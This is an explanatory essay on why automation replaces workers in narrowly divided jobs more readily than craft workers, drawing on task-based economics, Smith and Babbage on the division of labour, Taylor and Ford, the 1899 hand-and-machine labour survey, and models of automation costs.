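# Why automation replaces workers in narrowly divided jobs more readily than workers with craft and tacit knowledge

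## Jobs, tasks and the claim to be tested

Automation is the use of machines or software for work that people used to do. It has never affected all workers equally, and one old explanation is the way employers divide work. On this account, a worker who repeats one or two simple operations is easier to replace than a worker whose job includes many operations and depends on long practice. This claim needs testing because it combines several ideas about machines, jobs and what people learn at work, and one of them could be false even if the others are true.

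A packer at a textile factory repeats the same motion all day, sliding folded shirts into plastic sleeves. A toolmaker in a machine shop works from a drawing of a die, the metal form that a press uses to shape parts. The toolmaker decides on the order of the cuts, picks a steel, cuts it, measures the result, finds one face slightly too high and grinds it down.

A task is a unit of work that produces a definite result, such as a shirt packed in its sleeve or a metal surface ground to size. A job is the set of tasks that one employer pays one person to do. A narrow job, such as a packer's, consists of one or a few simple, repeated tasks that people usually learn in hours or days. A craft job, such as a toolmaker's, combines many interdependent tasks and takes years of practice to do well.

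Real occupations are less clear-cut than this pair. In O*NET's *Tool and Die Makers*, a profile in the US government's database of occupations, 83% of the toolmakers surveyed report a lot of freedom to make decisions, and 55% spend less than half their time on repetitive motions. In O*NET's *Packers and Packagers, Hand*, 55% of packers make repetitive motions continually or almost continually. But the packers' profile also lists a dozen tasks, including inspecting goods, weighing them and filling in records. Official figures for "packers" therefore describe a broader job than the one at the textile factory, and they probably understate whatever is special about very narrow work.

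A task is separable if an employer can take it out of a job and have it done elsewhere without making the other tasks harder or worse. Sleeving a shirt is separable, since the people who sew and press don't need to know who does it. Planning the cuts for a die is much less separable, because the person cutting is the one who finds out whether the plan was any good.

Task-specific skills are valuable only in jobs that involve the same task. Gibbons and Waldman argued that much of what people learn at work is task-specific. In *How general is human capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg (2010) measured this by comparing the tasks of the occupations people left with those of the occupations they entered. People tended to move to occupations with similar tasks, and task-specific skill accounted for up to 52% of overall wage growth. Gathmann and Schönberg also found that skills were more portable than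 earlier researchers had thought. A task-specific skill can still be portable if many other jobs involve that task.

### Why economists study tasks

Economists once measured the skill demands of an occupation mainly by how much schooling its workers had. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) distinguishes a task, which is an activity that produces output, from a skill, which is a capability that a worker has. Measuring by schooling blurs this distinction because schooling describes the worker and doesn't show which of the worker's activities a machine could take over.

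Occupations are also too coarse a unit, because their tasks change while their titles stay the same. Bank tellers moved from handling cash to serving customers, a change that counting job titles would miss.

The study that turned these observations into a research programme was Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. Researchers already knew that firms with more computers employed more graduates, but nobody had a satisfying account of why. Autor and colleagues asked what computers actually do, and answered that they follow explicit rules. A task is routine, in their sense, if a machine can accomplish it by following programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. (They took the second idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell.)

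They crossed this distinction with another, between manual work and work with information, and made a prediction for each combination:

- Computers should replace people in routine information work, such as record-keeping and calculation, and in routine manual work, such as sorting and repetitive assembly.
- Computers should make people more productive in non-routine information work, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and management.
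- Computers should do little either way in non-routine manual work, such as cleaning buildings and driving trucks.

The model behind the predictions fits on one line. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

where L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is non-routine labour and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine tasks in production. The plus sign does most of the work. Because routine labour and computers simply add together, one can stand in for the other, and routine workers cannot earn more than the computer that would replace them. When computers get cheaper, routine pay falls in proportion. Firms then use more routine input than before, all of the increase coming from machines, and this raises the value of non-routine labour, which multiplies the routine part and cannot be swapped for it. Workers who can do better in non-routine tasks switch to them.

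Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners had scored more than 12,000 occupations on 44 dimensions. They matched these scores to census and survey data on employment from 1960 to 1998, and ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved, with 50 as the average for 1960. Between 1970 and 1998, the average fell by 8.7 points for routine information tasks and by 4.3 for routine manual tasks. It rose by 6.8 points for non-routine analysis and by 11.5 for non-routine dealings with people. The shifts were largest in the industries that computerised fastest, and the link to computers was weak in the 1960s, before most firms had any. Almost half of the effect on demand for graduates came from changes within occupations, which is the best single argument for studying the tasks in a job and not just its title.

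An industry whose routine share in 1960 was 10 percentage points higher than another's was, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. However, the routine share explained only about a tenth of the differences between industries. Non-routine manual work also shrank in every decade, even though computers could do hardly any of it.

Scores for routine work can also fail to distinguish craft jobs from narrow ones. Autor and colleagues measured routine information work with a score for work that demands "the precise attainment of set limits, tolerances, or standards". They measured routine manual work by finger dexterity, and their examples include packing fruit and eggs. Packing fits that category, but a toolmaker also works with the fingers, to tolerances as fine as a ten-thousandth of an inch, and so could score as highly routine on both measures. Studies that use these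 scores are therefore not really comparing narrow jobs with craft jobs.

### What later work changed

The boundary between routine and non-routine tasks has moved. In 2003 Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a cheque as examples of non-routine tasks, and machines now do both. The 2003 definition allowed for this because it depends on what programmers can specify at a given time, but many readers took the categories as permanent.

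Later models put less weight on the categories. In the current approach, described in *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), production requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. Craft workers, low-skill workers, robots and people working alongside computerised equipment can all assemble a smartphone, so the task alone does not determine who does it. The newer models also distinguish between kinds of technology that Autor and colleagues had no need to separate. A better drill makes a worker faster at drilling, a robot takes over the drilling, and other inventions create new tasks, such as programming the robot.

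Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code after training on very large collections of examples, further weakens the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks, because it can do work for which nobody ever wrote down the rules. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), concludes that this distinction is no longer enough and proposes sorting tasks into simple and complex. The sorting depends on how much knowledge a task requires, how clear its goal is, how far it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. Dependence on other tasks is close to separability, so whether a task counts as simple or complex depends partly on how the employer divides the work.

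### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the textile factory buys a machine that puts shirts into sleeves, leaving the packers with no work to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the displacement effect, in which capital takes over tasks that labour used to do and labour's share of the value produced falls.

But the shirts are now cheaper to make. If the factory lowers its price and sells more of them, it needs more people to cut, sew and press. This is the productivity effect, and its size depends on how many more shirts customers buy at the lower price. If the machine removes a tenth of the labour hours in each shirt, the factory has to sell about 11% more shirts to employ as many hours as before. Customers may well buy that many more, or they may feel they own enough shirts. If they spend the money they save on other things, that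 can also create work in other industries.

The productivity effect may not outweigh the displacement of workers. Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, because they lose their work and the firm saves almost nothing. This is usually called "so-so automation" (del Rio-Chanona et al.). New tasks for people can offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

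The two effects also reach different people. Even if the factory sells 11% more shirts, none of the added work is packing. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. In a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation, wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. The losses stayed largely with the people whose tasks had been automated. These estimates leave out gains that reach everyone, so such a group did not necessarily end up 12% poorer.

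Simple versions of the task model are too optimistic about what happens to displaced workers. In these models, a displaced packer starts other work at once, perhaps for less money. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that real workers spend time unemployed and find that their skills do not fit the jobs on offer.

### The claim in four parts

The claim that narrow jobs are easier to automate than craft jobs comes apart into four, and different evidence would count against each.

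1. Dividing work into simple, separable tasks makes each task cheaper to mechanise. This would be wrong if machines took over undivided work just as readily.
2. Losing one task to a machine ends a narrow job but not a broad one. This would be wrong if employers usually broke up or abolished broad jobs once a machine could do part of them.
3. Skill that comes from long practice is hard to copy, because its holders cannot fully explain what they do. This would fail if machines could pick up the skill without an explanation. It could also be true and give no protection, if a new process made the skill unnecessary.
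4. Narrow skills are worth little to other employers, so people displaced from narrow jobs have a hard time. This would be wrong if they found comparable work quickly, or if displaced craft workers did worse.

The first three parts of the claim concern whether the work disappears, and the fourth concerns what happens to the worker afterwards. The claim is most likely to fail on the fourth part. A packer's skill may be worth little elsewhere, but it took only days to acquire. A toolmaker who can no longer sell years of training loses much more, even if some of that training is useful in other metal trades.

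None of the four implies that skilled work is safe. A job is high-skill if it takes people a long time to learn or if few can do it, whereas how hard it is to automate depends on what a machine would need to do it and how much that would cost. High-skill work is often hard to automate, but calculation takes people years of schooling and was among the first things computers did. Cleaning an office takes little training, and Autor and colleagues put it among the tasks that computers could barely affect.

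Projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show the same mismatch. The figures below come from its *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*, updated in October 2026, and *Hand Laborers and Material Movers*, updated in August 2026.

| Occupation | Usual training | Median pay, May 2025 | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine feeders and offbearers | Up to a month | $41,220 | 41,800 | −13% |
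| Tool and die makers | Long training on the job, or an apprenticeship of several years | $64,050 | 56,700 | −9% |
| Hand packers | Up to a month | $36,280 | 555,500 | −5% |
| Machinists | Long training on the job, or an apprenticeship of several years | $58,750 | 288,300 | +1% |
| All occupations | | $50,980 | | +3% |

The steepest projected fall is in about the narrowest job on the list, putting material into machines and taking it out again, as the claim implies. But toolmakers, who train for years, have the second-steepest fall, ahead of packers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the toolmakers' decline to automation, including computer-controlled machine tools that take over some of their tasks. These forecasts reflect demand as well as technology, and part of the packers' decline comes from shoppers who bag their own groceries at self-checkouts.

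With generative AI, the usual association may even reverse. A job's exposure to a technology is how far that technology could perform or speed up the job's tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that published measures agree that exposure to AI is higher in better-paid occupations. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, and they consider it unclear whether it will help or harm exposed workers.

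## How craft work was divided into simple subtasks

The idea that dividing work prepares it for machines goes back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith described pin making in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, a third cut it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Smith had seen a small shop where ten men together made about twelve pounds of pins a day, or roughly 4,800 pins each. He thought that someone working alone and untrained in the trade could not make twenty a day.

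Smith compared ten practised pin-makers with a novice, so the 240-fold gain combines the effects of dividing the work and of training. He gave no figure for a trained pin-maker working alone.

Smith attributed the gain from dividing work to greater dexterity, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and the invention of machines. As evidence on dexterity, he reported that boys who had only ever made nails could make 2,300 a day, while a smith who made them only now and then managed 1,000 at most. But each boy blew the bellows, heated the iron and forged the whole nail, so the example shows the effect of practice at making one product rather than the effect of narrow jobs.

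On machines, Smith argued that people who give their whole attention to one simple operation are likely to find an easier way of doing it. He told of a boy whose job was to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine as the piston rose and fell. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the engine and went off to play. Historians doubt the story, but it illustrates the argument well. The job consisted of one motion, the motion depended only on where the piston was, and a piece of string could do it. (Smith added that many other machines came from specialist machine-makers and from "philosophers", by which he meant something like scientists.)

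### Paying only for the skill each step needs

The mathematician Charles Babbage, in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), thought that Smith had missed the most important reason why dividing work lowers costs. An employer who divides a process can buy exactly the skill and strength that each step requires. A worker who does every step must be skilled enough for the hardest and strong enough for the heaviest, and will expect to be paid for that skill and strength all day. Babbage later found that the Italian economist Melchiorre Gioja had made the same point in 1815.

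Babbage worked the principle through for a pound of pins, about 5,500 of them. A shilling (s) was worth 12 pence (d).

| Step | Worker | Hours | Labour cost (pence) | Daily earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing wire | Man | 0.36 | 1.25 | 3s 3d |
| Straightening wire | Woman | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1s |
| | Girl | 0.30 | 0.14 | 6d |
| Pointing | Man | 0.30 | 1.78 | 5s 3d |
| Twisting and cutting heads | Boy | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4½d |
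| | Man | 0.04 | 0.21 | 5s 4½d |
| Fixing heads on | Woman | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1s 3d |
| Tinning | Man | 0.11 | 0.67 | 6s |
| | Woman | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3s |
| Papering | Woman | 2.13 | 3.20 | 1s 6d |
| Total | | 7.69 | 12.87 | |

The man who tinned the pins earned 6 shillings for a twelve-hour day, or 6 pence an hour. If he had made the whole pound himself in the same 7.69 hours, the labour would have cost about 46 pence instead of 13. That is 3.6 times as much, although Babbage wrote three and three-quarters. Dividing the work would save this money even if nobody worked faster, because the three best-paid operations took only about 6% of the time, while fixing the heads on took more than half.

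Babbage treated wages as a measure of skill, which is doubtful. Women and children worked about nine-tenths of the hours in this table, and the woman who helped with the tinning earned half as much as the man for the same time. Employers paid women and children less for many reasons besides skill, so some of the saving came from hiring people who had to accept low pay.

Babbage also saw that narrow training could lower wages. Apprentices in many trades served five or seven years, but a child who learned only one step of needle-making became useful quickly, so more parents would put their children to that step and the wage would fall. A parliamentary committee heard that watchmaking had 102 separate branches and that an apprentice learned only one. Only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in another branch without new training. This is an early description of task-specific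 skill and how it makes changing jobs harder.

Babbage thought machines grew out of divided work. Once each step needs only a simple tool, an inventor can join the tools together and drive them from one source of power. His example was an American pin machine that pulled out the wire, cut it, ground a rough point, ground a finer one and then formed the head. This was close to the order of work in the hand workshop, but the machine formed the head, the most expensive step, in a different way. The women in the workshop had threaded a tiny coil of wire onto each pin and hammered it tight. The machine squeezed the end of the pin's own wire into a head, so nobody had to make or attach a coil. The inventor could learn most of the sequence from the divided work without having to copy every task in it.

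### Dividing arithmetic

Babbage wrote another chapter on "the division of mental labour". In the 1790s the French government wanted a vast set of mathematical tables for its new decimal system, and put the engineer Gaspard de Prony in charge. De Prony calculated that he could not finish in his lifetime, even with three or four able assistants. Then he found Smith's book in a shop, opened it at the pages on pin-making, and decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way.

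De Prony divided the work among three groups:

- Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas that would be easiest to calculate.
- Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers, and later checked the results.
- Between sixty and eighty people did the remaining calculations, using only addition and subtraction.

Nine-tenths of the third group knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did.

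A table of squares illustrates the method that made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 have differences of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 larger than the last. To find the next square, someone can add 2 to 9 to get 11, then add 11 to 25 to get 36, without knowing how to multiply or what the table is for. Harder tables need more columns of differences, but the work is still addition.

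Babbage was building a machine to do these additions, and expected it to replace the whole third group. He expected the mathematicians to still be needed, to put formulas into a form the engine could use. He completed a working section, about a ninth of the planned calculating mechanism, but never the full engine. Even so, this is the clearest early case of the sequence the claim describes. Calculating a logarithm had been expert work. De Prony reduced most of it to a task that people with almost no training could do, which was then simple enough for Babbage to design a machine to do it.

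The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had already argued in general terms in the *Philosophy of Right* (1820) that dividing labour makes each person's work more abstract, meaning more detached from the finished product and from other people's work. He thought this made the work more mechanical, "until finally man is able to step aside and install machines in his place" (trans. T. M. Knox). Hegel offered no evidence on how often this happened or how long it took.

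### Taylor and Ford

An employer who divides work as Babbage described buys skill in smaller amounts, but each worker still knows how to do their part of the work. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted managers to take over that knowledge too. In *Shop Management* (1903), he wrote, "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop". In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he gave managers the job of collecting what workmen knew and of "classifying, tabulating, and reducing this knowledge to rules, laws, and formulae". A planning office would then write instructions telling each worker what to do, how to do it and how long it should take.

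Taylor's most serious attempt concerned machinists, who were craft workers. A machinist cutting steel on a lathe had to choose how fast to run the machine and how quickly to feed the tool along the metal, and made these choices from experience. Taylor and his colleagues ran tens of thousands of experiments over about 26 years, identified twelve variables that affected the best speed and feed, and built special slide rules that combined them. Taylor said that any good mechanic could then solve the problem in less than half a minute, without understanding the mathematics. He is not a wholly reliable source, since historians have shown that he embellished his most famous story, about labourers loading pig iron. The slide rules turned this part of the machinist's job, but not the rest, into codified knowledge that an employer could pass to someone else or eventually build into a machine.

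Henry Ford divided the work further. *My Life and Work* (1922), which he wrote with Samuel Crowther, describes the assembly of the magneto, which produced the spark for the engine. One worker assembling a whole magneto took about twenty minutes. Ford's managers split the job into 29 operations, still done by people, along a moving line, and the time fell to 13 minutes and 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches and adjusting its speed eventually cut the time to five minutes.

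Ford also said that 43% of the plant's jobs took no more than a day to learn, 36% took between a day and a week, 6% took one to two weeks, and 14% took between a month and a year. The last 1%, such as toolmaking and die sinking (cutting the shaped hollows in dies), took up to six years. These are percentages of jobs, not of workers, and they come from an employer who was proud of how little training he needed. Still, they suggest that nearly four-fifths of the jobs, those learned within a week, were narrow in the sense used here. They also suggest that even an extreme division of labour depended on a few toolmakers, who made the equipment that let everyone else learn so quickly.

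### Did division come before machines?

These accounts all suggest that employers divide work first and mechanise it second. The best systematic test comes from a US government survey. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate the effects of machinery. His agents chose specific products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade lace shoes. For each product, they listed every operation in a shop that used old-fashioned hand methods and in a modern factory. They recorded who did each operation, with what tools and power, and how long it took. The report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, appeared in 1899 and ran to almost 1,600 pages, but the survey was too complicated for Wright and his staff to analyse.

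Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, analysed digitised data on 610 matched pairs of hand and factory production. They counted 7,152 hand operations and 12,473 factory operations. In one case, shoes took 72 operations by hand and 173 in the factory. The median worker did two tasks under hand methods and one in the factory. Their 2014 draft, *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale in Late Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing*, describes a sharper contrast, in which two men made a plough by hand in 11 operations, whereas a factory used 52 workers and 97 operations.

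Some of this division needed no powered machinery. In the 2014 draft, Atack and colleagues found that workers began to specialise as soon as a shop grew from one person to a handful, even when it used hand methods. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compared about 4,400 operations, or groups of operations, that existed under both hand and factory methods. Even in the factory, only 55% of them used steam or water power.

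Factory workers completed these matched operations in about 17% of the time that hand workers had taken. Operations with powered machines sped up the most, but managers had probably installed machines where they expected to save the most time, which would exaggerate the machines' effect. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues gave a historian of technology a list of verbs describing the hand operations, such as "cutting", "sewing", "overseeing" and "finishing". The historian judged, without consulting the survey, which of these activities a machine could have done by 1900. Atack and colleagues used those judgements to predict where factories would mechanise, and estimated that power accounted for about a quarter of the gain in speed, compared with a third without the correction. Their measures of the division of labour accounted for another 16%, though this figure is only a correlation.

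In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) sorted the workers' job titles by skill. Averaged across the matched operations, skilled workers' share of the labour time fell from 44% under hand methods to 13% in the factory. If longer operations are given more weight, the share fell from 37% to 16%. Powered machinery accounted for about 16% of the shift towards less skilled workers and the division of labour for about 45%, although again they could not show that the division of labour was the cause.

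The share of skilled manual workers fell from 42% to under 18% in operations that never received a powered machine, and from 44% to 8% in mechanised operations. So dividing the work greatly reduced the share of craft workers even without powered machines.

Atack and colleagues measured skill by job title, so the deskilling they recorded does not mean that each operation became simpler. Waxing a sole counted as skilled work when a shoemaker did it, so giving that job to a factory operative counted as deskilling, even if waxing had never been hard. The factory was applying Babbage's principle by no longer paying a shoemaker's wage for tasks that did not need a shoemaker.

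The survey is weaker evidence on timing, because it compares different establishments rather than the same ones before and after a change. The hand records were on average 27 years older than the factory records. Wright's agents looked for the most modern factories, and the products were not a representative sample. Atack and colleagues point out that the division of labour was clearly increasing before steam and water power spread widely in the decades after the Civil War. They link it to railways and canals, which gave factories larger markets. A shop that sells a few pairs of shoes a week cannot keep one person busy trimming soles, but the factories in the survey typically made about 15 times as much of a product as the hand shops.

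Machines also changed how the work was divided. In Atack and colleagues' 2019 paper, factories had merged about 11% of hand tasks with others into single operations. A heavy sewing machine, for example, attached the outsole and fixed the shank of the shoe in one operation, where a shoemaker had needed two steps and two different awls. About three-quarters of these merged operations used power, compared with fewer than half of the operations that matched hand tasks one to one. So inventors did more than mechanise the small tasks that the division of labour had created.

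Another craft task disappeared without a machine replacing it on the shop floor. The hand shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved wooden lasts, the forms around which he built the shoes. Carving a pair took 54 minutes. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a supplier and used them for thousands of pairs of shoes. No machine had to measure feet, because customers now had to find a size that fitted.

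A third of all factory operations, such as firing boilers, supervising, inspecting and packing, had no counterpart in the hand shops. These new tasks took far more time than the abandoned hand tasks had. Dividing the work did not quickly displace workers. Atack and colleagues argue that specialising served factory workers well for much of the twentieth century, because the work took little training and led to fairly secure, well-paid jobs. Work was often divided first and mechanised later, but decades could pass between the two steps, and some work was mechanised without being divided first.

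### Efficiency or control

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers divided work both to cut labour costs and to gain power over their workers. Babbage's principle made labour cheaper, and Taylor's planning office separated thinking about the work from doing it. Once managers held the knowledge, workers lost their bargaining power along with their craft. Braverman expected this to happen across the economy, including in offices, as long as employers had to compete for profit.

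The survey supports part of this, since factories did replace craft workers with operatives, even without machines. But the sociologist Paul Attewell, in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), objected that studies of declining trades cannot establish a trend for the whole workforce, because skilled jobs may be growing somewhere else. He also doubted that employers always gain by removing skill. The American figures support his first objection. Katz and Margo, cited by Atack and colleagues, estimate that the share of skilled manual workers in US manufacturing fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910. The share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7 points, so most of the difference must have gone to white-collar work. Displaced shoemakers did not necessarily get those jobs, so Braverman could be right about what happened to particular crafts even if he was wrong about the average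 level of skill.

Stephen Marglin's *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) attacks Smith more directly. Marglin pointed out that a pin-maker could avoid losing time between tasks by doing each one for long enough, such as drawing wire for several days, then straightening it all, then cutting it. People quickly become dexterous at such simple tasks, and spending a lifetime on one is more likely to dull them than to make them inventors. Marglin argued that employers gave each task to a different person because this made the employer indispensable. A worker who can only point wires has nothing to sell until an employer combines the pointed wires with heads made by other workers.

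The historian David Landes replied in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that Marglin had neglected the savings from matching wages to skill, and that factories outcompeted home production only once powered machines made them cheaper. Babbage's figures support the point about wages. Marglin's pin-maker, who does each task in turn, resembles the worker whose pins would have cost 3.6 times as much. But Babbage also described a man, his wife and a child sharing the work of pointing the pins, so a family could divide labour by skill without a boss.

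The government survey cannot show whether factory workers were faster because factories were more efficient or because closer supervision made people work harder. They were faster even at operations without powered machines, which suggests greater efficiency, but Wright's agents measured hours, and harder work would also have reduced those.

Dividing a job may make each task easier to mechanise, but if Babbage and Landes are right about wages, it also makes the worker cheaper, so the employer saves less by buying a machine. Feng and Graetz (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*, built an economic model of this incentive. When two tasks are equally hard for engineers to automate, firms in the model automate the one that takes people longer to learn, because its workers earn more. Feng and Graetz think this helps explain why steam power and electricity replaced artisans on middling wages while jobs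 for low-paid operatives grew.

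## What it costs to hand one task to a machine

Besides the worker's wage, an employer who is thinking of buying a machine has to consider how hard the task is to mechanise. Dividing the work usually makes it easier. In a tailor's shop, whoever finishes sewing a shirt also wraps it, and few of the shirts are alike. In a textile factory where a packer does nothing else, the same task has five features that suit a machine:

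- The shirt is always in the same place. The previous worker folds every shirt to the same size and lays it on the same spot, so a machine can pick it up without looking for it.
- The cycle is fixed. The packer makes the same motions in the same order every few seconds and never has to decide what to do next.
- There are few exceptions. Someone earlier in the line has already removed the shirts with missing buttons.
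- The result is easy to check. Anyone can see whether the shirt is in its sleeve, but a toolmaker may have to run a die in the press to find out whether it works.
- There are many repetitions. All the factory's shirts pass through the hands of a few packers, so one machine can do a great deal of the packing.

Dividing car assembly into narrower jobs greatly shortened each worker's cycle. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average assembler at Ford once worked for 514 minutes before repeating the same operations. After managers divided the work finely, the cycle fell to 2.3 minutes, and the moving line of 1913 cut it to 1.2 minutes.

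### A rule for one task

A simplified rule shows how these features affect the employer's decision. The employer gains by automating a task if

F/N + r + c < w × t

Here F is the machine's fixed cost per year, including a share of its price and installation, and N is the number of times it does the task each year. The running cost of each repetition, such as electricity, is r. The cost of separating the task from the rest of the work is c, which includes carrying the shirt to the machine and inspecting the result. For the worker, w is the hourly cost and t is the time the task takes.

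Suppose a packer costs $25 an hour and packs a shirt in ten seconds, so the labor costs 6.9 cents per shirt. The machine costs $60,000 a year, and its running costs are negligible.

| Shirts per year | Fixed cost per shirt | Splitting cost per shirt | Machine, total | Packer | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 6 cents | 0 | 6 cents | 6.9 cents | Machine |
| 1,000,000 | 6 cents | 2 cents | 8 cents | 6.9 cents | Packer |
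| 20,000 | $3.00 | 0 | $3.00 | 6.9 cents | Packer |

At a million shirts, the machine saves the factory about $9,400 a year. If each shirt needs 2 cents' worth of extra handling or inspection, the factory loses about $10,600 instead. That extra cost raises the break-even point from 864,000 shirts a year to about 1.2 million.

Dividing the work raises N, because one worker's task now covers the whole factory's output. It usually lowers F, since a machine that makes one motion is simpler than one that makes twenty. It also means the factory has already paid most of c. The packer was already receiving shirts from one person and passing them to another, so replacing the packer with a machine may add little handling.

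But dividing the work also lowers the wage, w, as Babbage saw, and practice lowers the time per task, t. If packers accepted $18 an hour, packing a shirt by hand would cost 5 cents, and the machine would no longer pay for itself at a million shirts.

A toolmaker's tasks are expensive, but most come up too rarely to justify a machine of their own. The median American toolmaker earns about $31 an hour. Suppose grinding one kind of face takes ten minutes and the shop needs it 500 times a year. Each grinding costs about $5 in wages, over 70 times as much as packing a shirt, but a $60,000 machine that did nothing else would cost $120 per use.

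This calculation changes if one machine can do many different tasks. A firm can spread the fixed cost of a computer-controlled machine tool over every part the tool cuts, even if no two are the same. With generative AI, the developer spreads most of the fixed cost over millions of users, and a firm may pay only a subscription. The largest remaining cost is then often c, the time people spend explaining the task and checking the result.

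The rule leaves out differences in quality and the risk that the product will change before the machine has paid for itself. It also assumes that the employer stops paying for the seconds the machine saves, which is simple only if the task was the worker's whole job.

### Range and pace

The rule assumes a fixed division of work, but in practice firms choose the division and their machines together. Combemale and colleagues modeled both choices. In their model, making a product requires a long sequence of tasks. The firm divides the sequence into steps, assigns each step to a person or a machine, and decides how fast it must be done.

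Problems come up at random during a step, and longer steps have more of them. The model's main idea is that these problems add up differently for people and machines. For a perfect generalist, only the hardest problem counts, because anyone who can solve it can also solve the easier ones. For a perfect specialist, every problem adds to the difficulty, because being able to solve one is no help with the next. Both cases come from one formula for the difficulty of a step with n problems:

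X(n) = E[(X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)]

where E means the expected value, X₁ to Xₙ are the difficulties of the separate problems, and ρ measures how general the performer is, from 1 for the specialist to infinity for the generalist. Suppose each problem's difficulty is a random number between 0 and 1. A step with one problem has an expected difficulty of 0.5 for both. With nine problems, it is 0.9 for the generalist and 4.5 for the specialist. Combemale and colleagues assume that people are closer to the generalist and machines closer to the specialist.

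Working faster makes any step harder. Assuming this affects people more than machines, people have the advantage in long, varied steps and machines in short, fast ones.

Each cut between steps also creates a hand-over cost, which is c in the simple rule. Idle time is another cost, because a welding robot that finishes early usually stands idle, whereas a person can do something else. If a robot could do 1,000 welds in a shift but the firm needs only 100, each weld costs ten times as much as it would if the robot were busy all shift.

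The cheapest arrangement depends on how much the firm produces:

- At low volumes, the firm buys no machines, because they would stand idle too much of the time.
- At middle volumes, it mechanises steps of medium length. A machine would finish the shortest steps too quickly to stay busy, and the longest contain too many different problems for it.
- At high volumes, it mechanises everything except the longest steps.

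Combemale and colleagues call this pattern the "cone of automation". It supports the idea that craft jobs last longer, since the longest steps are the last to be automated at any production volume. But it also implies that the narrowest jobs are not always automated first. A worker may keep feeding parts into a machine for years because the factory is too small to keep a second machine busy doing it.

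Combemale and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 1899 government survey of hand and machine labour. In data on car bodies, steps that involved more joins ran more slowly, which confirmed one part of the model. This evidence fits the model but does not rule out other explanations. The assumption that people are more general than machines is also less secure than it was in 2021. The researchers expected machine learning to produce more general machines that switch between tasks more easily, which in their model leads to more automation of both high-skill and low-skill steps.

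### What four semiconductor firms automated

The same four researchers had better evidence from factories that make optoelectronic devices, which use light to send and receive information. For *Not all technological change is equal*, Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021) collected data on 481 production steps at four firms. The five designs they studied made up 42–44% of world output of these devices.

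Researchers rated each step's demands on dexterity, close vision and control of equipment, using O*NET's scale from 1 to 7. On the dexterity scale, putting coins into a parking meter is a 2 and assembling the inside of a wristwatch is a 6. They then used an engineering model to calculate how many operators a factory would need to make the same design with more or less automation. Automation and design changes usually happen at the same time, so keeping the design the same let them separate the two effects.

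Automation mainly removed jobs in the middle of the skill range. Machines took over simple assembly, such as picking up a component and placing it. Attaching optical fibres stayed manual at most firms, because the operator has to align the fibre in several directions while controlling the force of the grip. Firms could not easily split off part of that work for a machine. For applying glue, one industry expert said, "You're better off using skilled operators," explaining that most dispensing machines work straight down, while optical parts often need glue applied at other angles.

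Low-skill jobs, by contrast, survived because people had to load, unload and watch the new machines, and there was too little of this work to justify another machine. Some routine tasks, such as turning a part the right way round, also stayed manual, so a task can be routine without being worth automating.

The firms were also consolidating parts, designing several as one. In the modelled factory, going from low to medium consolidation reduced operators from 228 to 160. The losses came at the top and bottom of the skill range, while demand for mid-level skills rose. Some of the hardest assembly tasks disappeared because there were no longer separate parts to align. Elsewhere, consolidation combined easy and hard tasks in one step, where a mistake could ruin a more valuable part.

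Combemale and colleagues attribute both results to how easily the tasks can be separated. Their extreme example of inseparable work is a hammer blow, since one person can't start the swing and another finish it. A job requires enough skill for its hardest task, so combining tasks can raise the skill it requires. Automation took over tasks that were easy to separate, while consolidation made tasks harder to separate. The splitting cost therefore depends on the product's design as well as the work itself.

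The study also shows that automation saved less in countries with low wages. The cost ranges of the technologies overlapped and none was clearly cheapest, which suggests that firms had some choice about how much skilled work to keep.

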